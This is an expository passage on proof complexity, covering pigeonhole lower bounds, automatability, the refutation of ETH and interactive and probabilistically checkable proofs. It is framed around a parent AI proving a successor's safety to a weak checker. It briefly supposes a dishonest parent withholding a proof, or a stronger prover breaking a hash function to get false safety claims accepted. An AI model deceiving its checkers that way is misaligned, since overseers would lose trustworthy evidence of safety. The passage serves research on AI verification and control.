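Depth-d Frege proofs allow richer lines, which can be any formula in which "or" and "not" alternate at most d times. Pitassi, Beame and Impagliazzo recount how Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that pigeonhole proofs are still superpolynomial for every fixed depth. Håstad (2024), in *On small-depth Frege proofs for PHP*, raised the bound to exp(n^Ω(1/d)). This showed that depth of order log log n is not enough for polynomial-size proofs, which had been an open question for over thirty years. Proofs of size exp(n^O(1/d)) do exist, so only the constants are left to determine. The bounds weaken quickly as depth increases. If we ignore the constants,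 a million holes give an exponent of 1,000 at depth 2 but only 10 at depth 6.

Much less is known about bounded-depth Frege refutations of random formulas with three literals per clause. Gryaznov and Talebanfard proved the first nontrivial lower bound, showing that depth-k refutations have at least n^(1+ε) steps, up to a constant factor, where ε shrinks exponentially as k grows. That is barely more than the length of the formula.

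### Short proofs of the same formulas

Extended resolution adds extended Frege's naming rule to resolution. In 1976 Stephen Cook used it to give a short proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes. If one of the first n pigeons is in hole n, it moves to the hole of pigeon n + 1, and the rest of the first n stay where they are. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which a single clause forbids.

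Each round introduces new variables y_ij, each defined as "x_ij or (x_in and x_(n+1)j)", and derives the pigeonhole clauses for them. A round takes on the order of n³ steps, and the whole proof takes on the order of n⁴. Doubling n makes this proof about 16 times as long, but it squares the length of a proof that takes 2^(cn) steps.

Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary Frege systems also have polynomial-size proofs. His proof uses formulas that add up bits to count the pigeons and holes and compare the totals.

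So the pigeonhole principle has no short proofs in resolution or bounded-depth Frege, but has short ones in Frege and extended resolution. A claim that a property has no short proof is incomplete unless it specifies the proof system. Changing the system can also add little work for the checker. To accept Cook's proof, the only extra test a resolution checker needs is whether each definition introduces a new name.

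### Three results from autumn 2026

Some proof systems between resolution and Frege can do a little counting, and resolution over parities is one of the simplest. Its lines are disjunctions of linear equations modulo 2, such as "a + b + c is odd, or a + d is even". *Lower bounds for regular resolution over parities* (Efremenko, Garlik and Itsykson, 2023) proved an exponential lower bound for a restricted version and called a superpolynomial lower bound for the general system "a highly challenging open question".

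*An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) answered this question in September. The proof uses polynomial calculus, a system whose lines are polynomials and whose rules allow combining lines or multiplying a line by a variable. Braun assumes that a short refutation exists and uses extra variables to turn each of its lines into a polynomial of low degree. Braun then multiplies every line by a single polynomial f and removes the extra variables by substitution. A refutation in polynomial calculus ends in the line 1, which stands for the contradiction 1 = 0, so the altered one ends in f. The shorter the original refutation, the fewer conditions f has to meet, and if the refutation is short enough, a suitable f must exist. But a separate argument proves that the pigeonhole axioms don't yield any such f at low degree, so the short refutation can't exist.

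*A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (Pang, 2026) turned this into a general tool in October. If polynomial calculus needs degree D to refute a formula with n variables and narrow clauses, resolution over parities needs at least exp(Ω(D²/n)) lines. This relation has the same form as the width–size relation, with degree in place of width, and it converts many older degree bounds into size bounds.

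Pang's method also applies to AC⁰[p]-Frege, whose lines are bounded-depth formulas with extra gates that count modulo a prime p. It works there only if the degree required for a refutation is extremely close to n/2. Conneryd (2026) proved in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* that random formulas with about log n literals per clause require a degree close enough to n/2 for the method to work at depth 2. This gives a lower bound of n^Ω(√log n), which is superpolynomial but far from exponential. Conneryd also found refutations of these formulas whose degree is slightly too low for the method to work at depth 3, so extending it to that depth will require different formulas.

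AI systems did much of the mathematics in all three papers. Braun writes that AI models produced the mathematics under Braun's direction, and Lean has checked a formal proof of the main theorem and everything it depends on. Pang supplied an outline of the proof, and ChatGPT essentially proposed the central arguments. Conneryd writes that the proofs were conceived mainly by two ChatGPT models. Braun's and Conneryd's preprints appeared less than two months apart, so a list of open problems in this field now goes out of date quickly.

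### What an exponential bound means at real sizes

Braun's theorem has explicit constants, so one can calculate which proof lengths it rules out. It concerns a compact encoding of the pigeonhole principle with n + 1 pigeons and n = 2^ℓ holes, in which ℓ bits give the label of each pigeon's hole. Every bit pattern labels a hole, so the formula only has to forbid two pigeons from sharing one, with one clause for each pair of pigeons and each label. For ℓ of 32 or more, every refutation in resolution over parities has more than exp(n/(32768 ℓ²)) lines.

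| ℓ | Holes | Clauses in the formula | Lines in any refutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10²⁸ | more than 4 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 33 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7 × 10³⁵ | more than 10^9,107 |

In the smallest case, ℓ = 32, n/(32768 ℓ²) is 2³² divided by 2²⁵, or 128, and the lower bound is e¹²⁸, about 4 × 10⁵⁵ lines. A machine that wrote a billion billion lines per second would need about 10³⁰ years to write that many, but no machine could store the formula either. The square of the number of clauses is about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷, which is more than the bound, so the theorem doesn't exclude a proof whose length is quadratic in the length of the formula. Adding one bit per label makes the formula eight times as large and nearly squares the bound. From that size on, the bound exceeds the square of the number of clauses by a rapidly growing factor.

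A formula that fits on an ordinary computer is far below this range. With ℓ = 10 there are 1,024 holes and about 540 million clauses. The theorem does not apply at this size, and if it did, its expression would give a lower bound of e^0.0003, which excludes only proofs of a single line. This is not evidence that short proofs exist for 1,024 holes. Braun did not try to optimize the constant 32,768, and the shortest proofs may be enormous at sizes well below those where the theorem gives a useful bound. An asymptotic bound shows that proof length must eventually become enormous, but we need either good constants or measurements to tell whether it already has at a given size.

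### Multiplication

Liew's theorem is about a formula much closer to what engineers would want to verify than pigeonhole formulas or random clauses are. The formula states that two multiplication circuits agree on (xy)z = x(yz) for n-bit numbers, and any resolution proof of it has size at least 2^Ω((n/log n)^(1/4)). The bound covers most of the standard multiplication circuits that solvers use, and a related exponential bound holds for bounded-depth Frege.

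The proof shows that ordinary arithmetic contains a relative of the pigeonhole principle. Liew fixes x and z to numbers with few 1s, whose positions represent the points of a graph, and leaves some bits of y free to represent its edges. A resolution proof of associativity can then be turned into one, no longer than the original, that the graph's points can't all be paired off along its edges. Itsykson, Slabodkin and Sokolov had already shown that this is hard to prove in resolution for suitable graphs. A specification can therefore contain a hard counting problem that nobody intended to include.

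Commutativity, xy = yx, counts as easy because Beame and Liew found resolution proofs of it whose size grows polynomially, as n⁶ log n. If the unknown constants are set to 1, that expression is about 4 × 10¹¹ at 64 bits, while the expression in the exponential bound for associativity is less than 4. An engineer therefore can't tell from the words "polynomial" and "exponential" which of the two proofs is feasible for a 64-bit processor.

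In practice, engineers change the proof system. Liew reports that all the major solvers for fixed-width arithmetic rewrite products into a standard order and grouping before translating the problem into clauses, so the SAT solver never has to prove associativity. In Lean, a short induction proves that multiplication of whole numbers is associative, which covers every bit length at once. One must also prove that the circuit multiplies correctly, but that proof too can be a general argument about how the circuit is built.

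### Systems with no known strong bounds

The strongest results for each system, for any family of formulas, look like this at the end of 2026:

| Proof system | What a line may be | Best type of lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | a clause | exponential |
| Resolution over parities | a disjunction of equations modulo 2 | exponential |
| Bounded-depth Frege | a formula of fixed depth | exponential |
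| AC⁰[p]-Frege, depth 2 | the same, with gates that count modulo p | superpolynomial |
| AC⁰[p]-Frege, depth 3 and above | the same, with gates that count modulo p | nothing superpolynomial |
| Frege | any formula | nothing superpolynomial |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with names for long ones | nothing superpolynomial |

There is a concrete plan for proving lower bounds for AC⁰[p]-Frege. *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* (2026) reduces the pigeonhole case to bounding one combinatorially defined probability. The position is worse for Frege, where even plausible candidates for hard formulas are scarce because the usual ones have polynomial-size proofs, as Pitassi and Tzameret point out in *Algebraic Proof Complexity*.

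Some researchers suspect that there is a fundamental obstacle to proving lower bounds for extended Frege. *Efficient Adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) shows that several major lower bounds are constructive, in the sense that each yields an efficient program that answers a prover's questions as if an unsatisfiable formula were satisfiable, without the prover finding a contradiction. It also shows that, under an additional assumption, a similar program for extended Frege and certain formulas would give an efficient way to tell satisfiable formulas from those with short extended Frege refutations. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. If they are right, a lower bound for these formulas will need a less constructive argument.

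Some formulas state that no circuit below a certain size computes a certain function. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) describes a conjecture of Krajíček and Razborov that extended Frege has no polynomial-size proof of any such formula once the size limit is superpolynomial. An AI system could face this obstacle if it tried to prove that no successor below a certain size could have some ability. The conjecture doesn't cover the claim that one particular successor never performs a forbidden act, because that claim is about a single known circuit.

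### From hard formulas to successors

Each of these theorems concerns a particular family of formulas, or most formulas drawn from a particular random distribution, so they don't show that a parent can't verify a much larger successor. To apply one to a successor, somebody would have to show that the successor's safety claim contains a hard formula, as Liew did for multiplication, and that the hard part is large enough for the bound to matter.

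Even then, the conclusion would hold only for the weak system in the theorem. A capable verifier would use something like Lean, which can reproduce any extended Frege proof with at most polynomial growth in length. A superpolynomial lower bound for Lean would therefore imply one for extended Frege, and nobody has proved one for any family of formulas. Nobody has ruled out that every true claim of the form "this circuit never does that" has a Lean proof of polynomial length. Few complexity theorists believe this, since it would make NP equal to coNP.

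Lean has no known lower bound because such bounds are hard to prove, so the lack of one also gives a parent no reason to expect that the proof it needs is short.

The theorems do help in choosing tools. A parent that relies on resolution is likely to have trouble when a specification depends on counting or multiplication. Faster hardware will not help for long, because each extra bit or pigeon can multiply the work. Letting the verifier define new names, or proving the arithmetic part by induction, removes the difficulty for every pigeonhole formula and every identity discussed here.

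## The cost of finding proofs

Even if a short proof of its successor's safety exists, a parent system may be unable to find it. Complexity theorists call a proof system automatable if some algorithm finds a proof of every provable statement in time polynomial in the length of that statement's shortest proof. Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz introduced the definition in the late 1990s. Under this definition, the algorithm may take a long time on statements that have only long proofs.

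According to *The Proof Analysis Problem* (Arteche, Atserias and colleagues, 2025), tree-like resolution is the only nontrivial system with a search algorithm that comes close to polynomial time. In that system a proof may use each derived line only once, so a lemma needed twice must be derived twice. The search takes quasi-polynomial time, growing roughly as s^(log s), where s is the length of the shortest proof. For a proof of a million lines, s^(log₂ s) is about 10¹²⁰.

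If P = NP, every proof system is automatable. Whether some proof of length s begins with a given string of symbols is an NP question, so a program that answered such questions quickly could build a proof one symbol at a time. Any theorem that a system is not automatable must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP.

### Why automating resolution is NP-hard

Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that this assumption is enough for resolution. They showed how to turn any program that automates resolution into a fast program for SAT.

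The method converts a CNF formula φ on n variables into a second formula, Ref_s(φ), which encodes the claim that φ has a resolution refutation of s lines. The variables of Ref_s(φ) describe the s unknown lines by specifying which literals each line contains and which two earlier lines it comes from. The clauses of Ref_s(φ) require every line to be a clause of φ or a correct resolution step, and the last line to be the empty clause.

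If some assignment α satisfies φ, then φ has no refutation, so Ref_s(φ) is unsatisfiable. Pudlák showed in 2003 that Ref_s(φ) then has a short resolution refutation. It goes through the unknown lines in order and derives, for each, a single clause saying "this line contains a literal that α makes true". This holds for the original clauses because α satisfies them, and each resolution step preserves it. But the last line must be empty, which is a contradiction.

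If φ is unsatisfiable, no such α exists to guide the argument. Atserias and Müller proved that every resolution refutation of Ref_s(φ) then has at least 2^Ω(s/n) lines. With s = n², that is exponential in n. (If φ really has a refutation of s lines, Ref_s(φ) is satisfiable and has no refutation at all.)

To decide whether φ is satisfiable, one would run the automating program on Ref_s(φ) for a fixed polynomial number of steps. If φ is satisfiable, the program must find the short refutation in that time, so if it finds none, φ is unsatisfiable.

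It is NP-hard even to tell whether a formula's shortest refutation has polynomial or exponential length, so an AI system verifying its successor has no efficient general way to estimate how long a proof search will take before starting it.

### Stronger systems and encryption

A stronger proof system can shorten the proof, as extended Frege does for the pigeonhole formulas, but it does not make the proof easy to find. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that extended Frege is not automatable if certain standard encryption methods are secure, and Bonet, Pitassi and Raz extended the result to some weaker Frege systems.

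The argument shows how an automating program could be used to break encryption. Let A₀(x) state that x is a valid decryption of a given ciphertext and that the one bit hidden in it is 0, and let A₁(y) state that y is a valid decryption and the bit is 1. The ciphertext has only one decryption, so the two statements cannot both be satisfiable, and extended Frege can carry out enough number theory to prove this briefly. If the hidden bit is 0, substituting the true decryption for x in that short proof leaves a short refutation of A₁(y) alone. If the hidden bit is 1, A₁(y) is satisfiable and has no refutation. An eavesdropper could therefore run the automating program on A₁(y) for a limited time and learn the bit from whether it finds a refutation.

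This method doesn't work for resolution, which probably can't prove the number theory it requires. It does work for bounded-depth Frege, under somewhat stronger assumptions about encryption. All these results assume more than P ≠ NP, since someone could break the encryption methods even if P ≠ NP.

### Proofs that hide the reason

The Atserias–Müller argument does not readily carry over to extended Frege, where it would let us replace the assumption about encryption with P ≠ NP. The argument uses statements of the form "φ has no resolution refutation of s lines". Such a statement is true if φ is satisfiable, and also if φ is unsatisfiable but all its refutations are longer. Resolution has short proofs of these statements only in the first case, so a short proof shows that φ is satisfiable. Extended Frege might have short proofs in both cases.

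Arteche and colleagues turned this into a computational question, the Proof Analysis Problem. Given a formula φ and a proof, in some chosen system, that φ has no resolution refutation of s lines, the task is to decide whether φ is satisfiable. If the proof is a short resolution proof and s is at least n³, their algorithm extracts a satisfying assignment from it in polynomial time. If the proof is in extended Frege or any system that can simulate it, the problem is NP-complete. A program that automates extended Frege could therefore produce a valid proof that doesn't help its user decide whether φ is satisfiable.

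In November 2026, Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues found the same barrier in much weaker proof systems, in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*. The proof analysis problem is NP-hard from depth-2 Frege upward, if the reduction may take quasi-polynomial time. It remains open whether automating these systems is itself NP-hard, and an answer will need a different argument or different formulas.

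In the 2025 paper, Arteche and colleagues also construct unsatisfiable formulas for every sufficiently strong theory, including the usual axioms of set theory. All resolution refutations of these formulas are exponentially long, but the theory cannot prove even a quadratic lower bound on their length. A parent whose search for a short refutation keeps failing may therefore be right to give up, yet unable to prove that no short refutation exists.

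A more hopeful open question is whether a polynomial-time algorithm can tell satisfiable formulas from those that have short resolution refutations. Atserias asks this question and reported in 2025 that experts had no consensus on it. The algorithm would not have to produce a refutation, and it could give any answer on unsatisfiable formulas without a short one. The Atserias–Müller reduction does not settle the question because, when φ is unsatisfiable, Ref_s(φ) may also be unsatisfiable and have no short refutation, so the algorithm could give any answer on it.

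A parent could use such an algorithm to check a design. If the algorithm reported that the formula describing a misbehavior was unsatisfiable, the design would be safe. The log of the run, together with a proof that the algorithm is correct, would be a certificate, though not a resolution proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time, but NP-hardness doesn't determine how much an algorithm can improve on exhaustive search. For a quarter of a century, the standard working assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three literals per clause, needs 2^(cn) time on the worst formulas with n variables. Under the strong version, SETH, the constant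 c approaches 1, the value for exhaustive search, as clauses get wider.

Both are false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of any formula with clauses of fixed width in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent is o(n), so it eventually drops below every fixed fraction of n. A Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" for outside experts to turn into understanding.

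Anthropic released a separate algorithm with the same bound, also formalized in Lean. According to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that ETH is false.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's algorithm handles a formula with few clauses per variable. The algorithm first groups the clauses into clusters. Within each cluster, it assigns a candidate value to every occurrence of a variable, and equality tests between clusters check that these values agree. The number of satisfying assignments is a sum, over all combinations of candidate values, of a product with one factor per cluster.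 Computing this sum directly takes time exponential in the number of bits that the clusters share.

The algorithm groups the clusters into K nodes and arranges these in a square grid. It then rewrites the equality tests as a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative. For each term, it merges the nodes of every row or of every column, whichever takes less computation, and treats the smaller network the same way. Each extra level of this recursion roughly squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. After ℓ levels, log K has grown by a factor of about 2^ℓ and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of about 2^(ℓ/2), so the exponent falls as 1/√log K. K can be as large as a small fixed power of n, which gives the √log n. The log log n factor comes from a preliminary step that splits a dense formula into sparser ones.

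### Which hardness results fall

Researchers had used ETH and SETH to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists three of the best-known:

- Finding the largest clique (a set of vertices that are all connected to each other) in a graph with n vertices takes 2^Ω(n) time.
- Finding a clique of size k takes roughly n^Ω(k) time, so simple enumeration is essentially optimal.
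- Finding two orthogonal vectors among n vectors takes almost n² time, if their dimension grows faster than log n.

These results have lost their support. That doesn't make them all false, but the first one is. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for Independent Set, the problem of finding many vertices with no edges between them. Swapping edges and non-edges turns that problem into the clique problem.

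Other problems gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected set of vertices. A natural encoding of connectedness uses about n log n variables, and the extra log n factor outweighs the √log n that the algorithm saves. In the Computational Complexity post, Lance Fortnow says the same of Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem.

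Much of the rest survives in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt (1990), which says that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting it, because their exponent, n log log n/√log n, eventually exceeds n^0.99. If a translation from 3-SAT squares the size of the instance, ETH ruled out algorithms with exponent o(√L) for the target problem, and the older hypothesis still rules out L^(1/2−ε), which is a tiny loss for most purposes. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproven, and before October most people would have expected ETH to hold.

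The Atserias–Müller theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. The lower bounds on proof length for resolution, resolution over parities and bounded-depth Frege would hold even if P = NP, because they concern which proofs exist and assume nothing about the speed of algorithms.

### The bound at real sizes

The O in the exponent hides a constant. Setting it to 1 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives a feel for how slowly the bound improves on exhaustive search, whose exponent is n:

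| Variables n | n log log n/√log n |
| --- | --- |
| 65,536 | 1.00n |
| 10⁶ | 0.97n |
| 10⁹ | 0.90n |
| 10¹² | 0.84n |
| 2⁴⁷¹ (about 10¹⁴²) | 0.41n |

The last row is where the expression catches up with the running time of the best earlier deterministic algorithm for 3-SAT, about 2^(0.4092n). The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A constant of 1 is also far too optimistic. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text does so below 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

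Anthropic's algorithm has a similar problem. Majdoddin estimates that the algorithm, as written, can't beat earlier methods on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. More careful accounting reduces this threshold to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). For sparse formulas with as many clauses as variables, the improved threshold is about 2⁴²⁰.

Majdoddin argues that better constants won't close the gap. For a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's recursion, he finds no possible gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside that class, but he estimates that its threshold would stay near 2^370,000 variables even with improvements that nobody has proved. A new idea could still produce a gain at smaller sizes, because the class excludes some ways of merging nodes that no known algorithm uses.

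For verification, n is also the wrong quantity to measure, because the formula for a circuit has a variable for every gate as well as every input. For a circuit with 1,000 input bits and a million gates, the expression in the table gives 2^967,000, whereas a truth table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, which is already too many to check. The method can beat a truth table only if the circuit has few gates per input bit. Programs raise the same difficulty. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the refutation slightly speeds up the search for an input that makes a program misbehave within T steps, but the new exponent is nearly proportional to T, however short the input is.

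Fortnow considered whether some version of the algorithm could help solve SAT problems in practice, and wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it "will never beat" conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the method today's main SAT solvers use. This prediction is unproven, but the thresholds above strongly support it for existing algorithms.

### A transcript that is shorter than any resolution proof

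The refutation does imply an upper bound on proof length. Under Cook and Reckhow's definition, the full log of a correct solver is a proof. If one of the new algorithms counts zero satisfying assignments, its log is therefore a proof of length 2^o(n) that the formula is unsatisfiable.

By contrast, if a random formula has three literals per clause and its number of clauses is a large enough fixed multiple of n, every resolution refutation of it almost certainly has at least 2^Ω(n) lines. For large enough n, the log is therefore shorter than any resolution refutation of the same formula. CDCL solvers produce resolution refutations, so tuning could not make one reproduce the new algorithm's reasoning at comparable length.

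The same argument limits the lower bounds that can be proved for stronger systems. Lean can prove that the algorithm is correct and then verify the log of a run step by step. Every unsatisfiable 3-CNF formula with n variables therefore has a Lean proof of length 2^o(n). This rules out a 2^Ω(n) lower bound for Lean on such formulas, though a superpolynomial one is still possible.

None of this saves a verifier any disk space. At a million variables, even the generous constant gives a log of 2^967,000 steps.

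### Successors that somebody designed

If P ≠ NP, no search program for resolution can guarantee a proof in polynomial time whenever a short one exists. This is a worst-case result, so the same program might still succeed on every formula that a particular parent gives it. The hard formulas in the Atserias–Müller proof describe unknown refutations of other formulas. There is no obvious reason for a drug pump's controller to contain such a refutation, and a controller doesn't resemble randomly drawn clauses either.

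But design doesn't guarantee an easy search, and a builder can use the encryption argument to construct a counterexample. The builder encrypts the bit 0 and makes a circuit that misbehaves only on an input that decrypts the ciphertext to 1. No such input exists, so the circuit is safe. Because the builder knows the true decryption, they can substitute it into the general argument to get a short extended Frege proof of safety. A parent that receives only the circuit has to find a proof without knowing the decryption, and a method that always succeeded at this would break the encryption.

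The circuit is equally safe in both situations and its shortest proof is the same length, but in only one does the proof come with the design. A parent that builds its own successor can, like the circuit's builder, choose components whose safety it knows how to prove and write the proof as it goes. The recipient then only has to check the proof, as in proof-carrying code.

That advantage depends on the parent having reasons it could write down. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until it performs well, but does not produce an argument that the network will never do something forbidden. So although the parent knows every weight, it still has to search for a proof as an outsider would. The theorems in this area cover worst cases and random formulas, and a trained network is neither, so they do not predict how long that search would take.

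## Weak checkers helped by untrusted provers

Necula and Lee showed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) that an operating system can safely run machine code from an untrusted source if the code comes with a safety proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The general method, which Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes in detail, has three steps:

1. The consumer of the code publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations the code may perform and the conditions for each.
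2. The producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer computes a formula from the code whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy, and checks that the attached proof proves this formula.

Once the consumer has checked the proof, the code can run any number of times without further checks. The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote it. If somebody tampers with the code, the formula usually changes and the old proof is no longer valid for it. If the altered code and proof still pass, the altered code is also safe.

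Necula's main example is a hand-optimized assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. The producer has to supply an invariant for its loop, a statement that is true whenever execution reaches the start of the loop. Here the invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. The proof shows that the invariant is true at first and that each pass preserves it, so the proof covers lists of every length. Someone who sees only the machine code may have trouble finding a suitable invariant, but the programmer usually had one in mind while writing the loop.

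The consumer has to trust its policy, the proof checker and the program that computes the formula. In Cedilla Systems' implementation, that last program has 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it could lead the checker to accept a proof of the wrong formula.

### Designing a successor and its proof together

In a verified handoff, the parent can be the producer, and the consumer can be a small checker that people have examined. If the policy and the checker are correct, a dishonest parent can't get an unsafe design accepted, even if it is far more capable than the checker, though it can still withhold a proof.

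The parent can also choose a design because it is easy to prove safe, such as a drug pump with a filter on its doses. The filter can enforce a limit that depends on earlier doses. If it blocks any dose that would take the total for the past hour above 10 milligrams, its invariant is "the total for the past hour is at most 10 milligrams". The proof must also show that no other code can reach the pump or alter the filter's records. The rest of the controller can then grow without lengthening the proof about doses.

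If the requirement is instead that the controller choose the right drug, the proof has to cover how it chooses, and a trained network comes with no invariants for that. Even if a proof exists, the checker must read all of it, which is a problem if the proof is as long as the 200-terabyte one about Pythagorean triples.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can avoid reading a long proof if it may ask questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can't question. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, a verifier with limited computing power sends a prover questions that depend on random choices. The protocol must meet two conditions:

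- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, at least with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier except with small probability, whatever strategy it uses.

If a false claim passes with probability 1/4, it passes ten independent repetitions with probability of about one in a million.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" this way, and PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. PSPACE includes every question like "does this circuit ever misbehave?", because a program can try the inputs one at a time, reusing the same memory. So every safe circuit has an interactive proof of safety that a polynomial-time verifier can check, even if NP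 ≠ coNP and some safe circuits have no short written proof of safety in a given proof system.

### The sumcheck protocol on a voting circuit

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of 0 and 1. Take the circuit that acts when at least two of three monitors approve. If 1 stands for approval, its output equals

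g(a, b, c) = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

for all eight inputs. The sum of g over these inputs is therefore the number of inputs on which the system acts, which is 4.

The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime, here 11, so 16 counts as 5. It lets a, b and c take any value from 0 to 10, although only 0 and 1 have a meaning in the circuit. In round 1, the prover adds up g over the four combinations of b and c and sends the result as a polynomial in a. An honest prover sends 2a + 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at a = 0 and a = 1, here 1 and 3, add up to the claimed total of 4. It then picks a random value for a, say 3, where the polynomial equals 7. The prover must now show that g(3, b, c) adds up to 7 over the four combinations of b and c, and the next round treats b the same way.

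Now suppose that a dishonest prover claims a total of 5.

| Round | Honest polynomial | Dishonest polynomial | Verifier's random choice | Honest value | Dishonest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2a + 1 | 3a + 1 | a = 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | b + 3 | 4b + 3 | b = 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 6c + 7 | 2c + 7 | c = 2 | 8 | 0 |

Each dishonest polynomial passes the test for its round. In round 1, for example, its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. But after round 3 the verifier computes g(3, 6, 2) itself and gets 8, not 0, so it rejects the claim.

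The dishonest prover can't send the honest polynomial in round 1, because that polynomial's values add up to 4, not to the false total. It has to send a different line, which agrees with the honest one in at most one of the 11 places. If the verifier picks that place, the prover's next claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise it has another false claim to defend. So the false total passes with probability at most 1 − (10/11)³, or about 25%. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the probability is below one in 10¹⁷. In general it is at most nd/p, for n variables, degree d in each variable and a prime p.

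Proving that monitor c can't trigger an action alone means multiplying g by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 when a and b are both 0 and 0 otherwise, and proving that the sum is zero. The same method works for larger circuits if each clause of their CNF formula is translated into a polynomial. For instance, "not p or a" becomes 1 − p(1 − a), which is 0 only if p is true and a is false. The product of these polynomials is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum over all assignments is zero. The prime must exceed the largest possible count, because 11 counterexamples would sum to zero modulo 11.

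For 100 monitors, the sumcheck protocol takes 100 rounds, and the verifier needs only thousands of operations. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle, so the checker's users do not have to rely on an informal argument that it is correct.

The prover's job is much harder. For 100 variables, it must sum over 2⁹⁹ combinations to compute the first message, unless the polynomial has structure that allows a shortcut. This can be more work than finding an ordinary proof, because the prover must compute exact sums, including at values that have no meaning in the circuit. Verification tools sometimes exploit structure to avoid going through cases one by one. For example, a symbolic model checker uses compact diagrams to represent huge sets of a system's states, and *iSMC* (2026) combines such a tool with interactive certification.

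### Proofs that a checker barely reads

It can also be easy to check a written proof without reading all of it. An ordinary proof can contain one false line among a billion correct ones, which random sampling would probably miss. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is an encoding that spreads every error so widely that any purported proof of a false claim fails a fixed fraction of random spot checks, so more checks give more confidence. According to the summary of the PCP theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), any NP certificate can be efficiently encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check.

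In a related result, the verifier can question two provers separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) reports that the verifier can then check a computation of T steps in time polynomial in log T, plus time roughly proportional to the length of the input. The claim being checked can be that some proof exists that a given checker would accept. For a 200-terabyte proof, the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits is about 51, so in principle a small checker can confirm a proof too large for it to store.

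In practice, a single prover stores the encoded proof, sends a short cryptographic hash that commits the prover to that proof, and reveals only the places the verifier picks. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed this approach in the 1990s. *State of the Art Report* (2023) distinguishes the result, called an argument, from a proof because it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A prover that could break the hash function could get false claims accepted. This risk matters more for a handoff than for most uses, because the prover may be much more capable than the people who judged the hash function secure.

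Neither method makes an infeasible search feasible. For a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, log T is about 1,000, so the verifier's work would be manageable, but no prover could compute the table.

### Debate about human judgments

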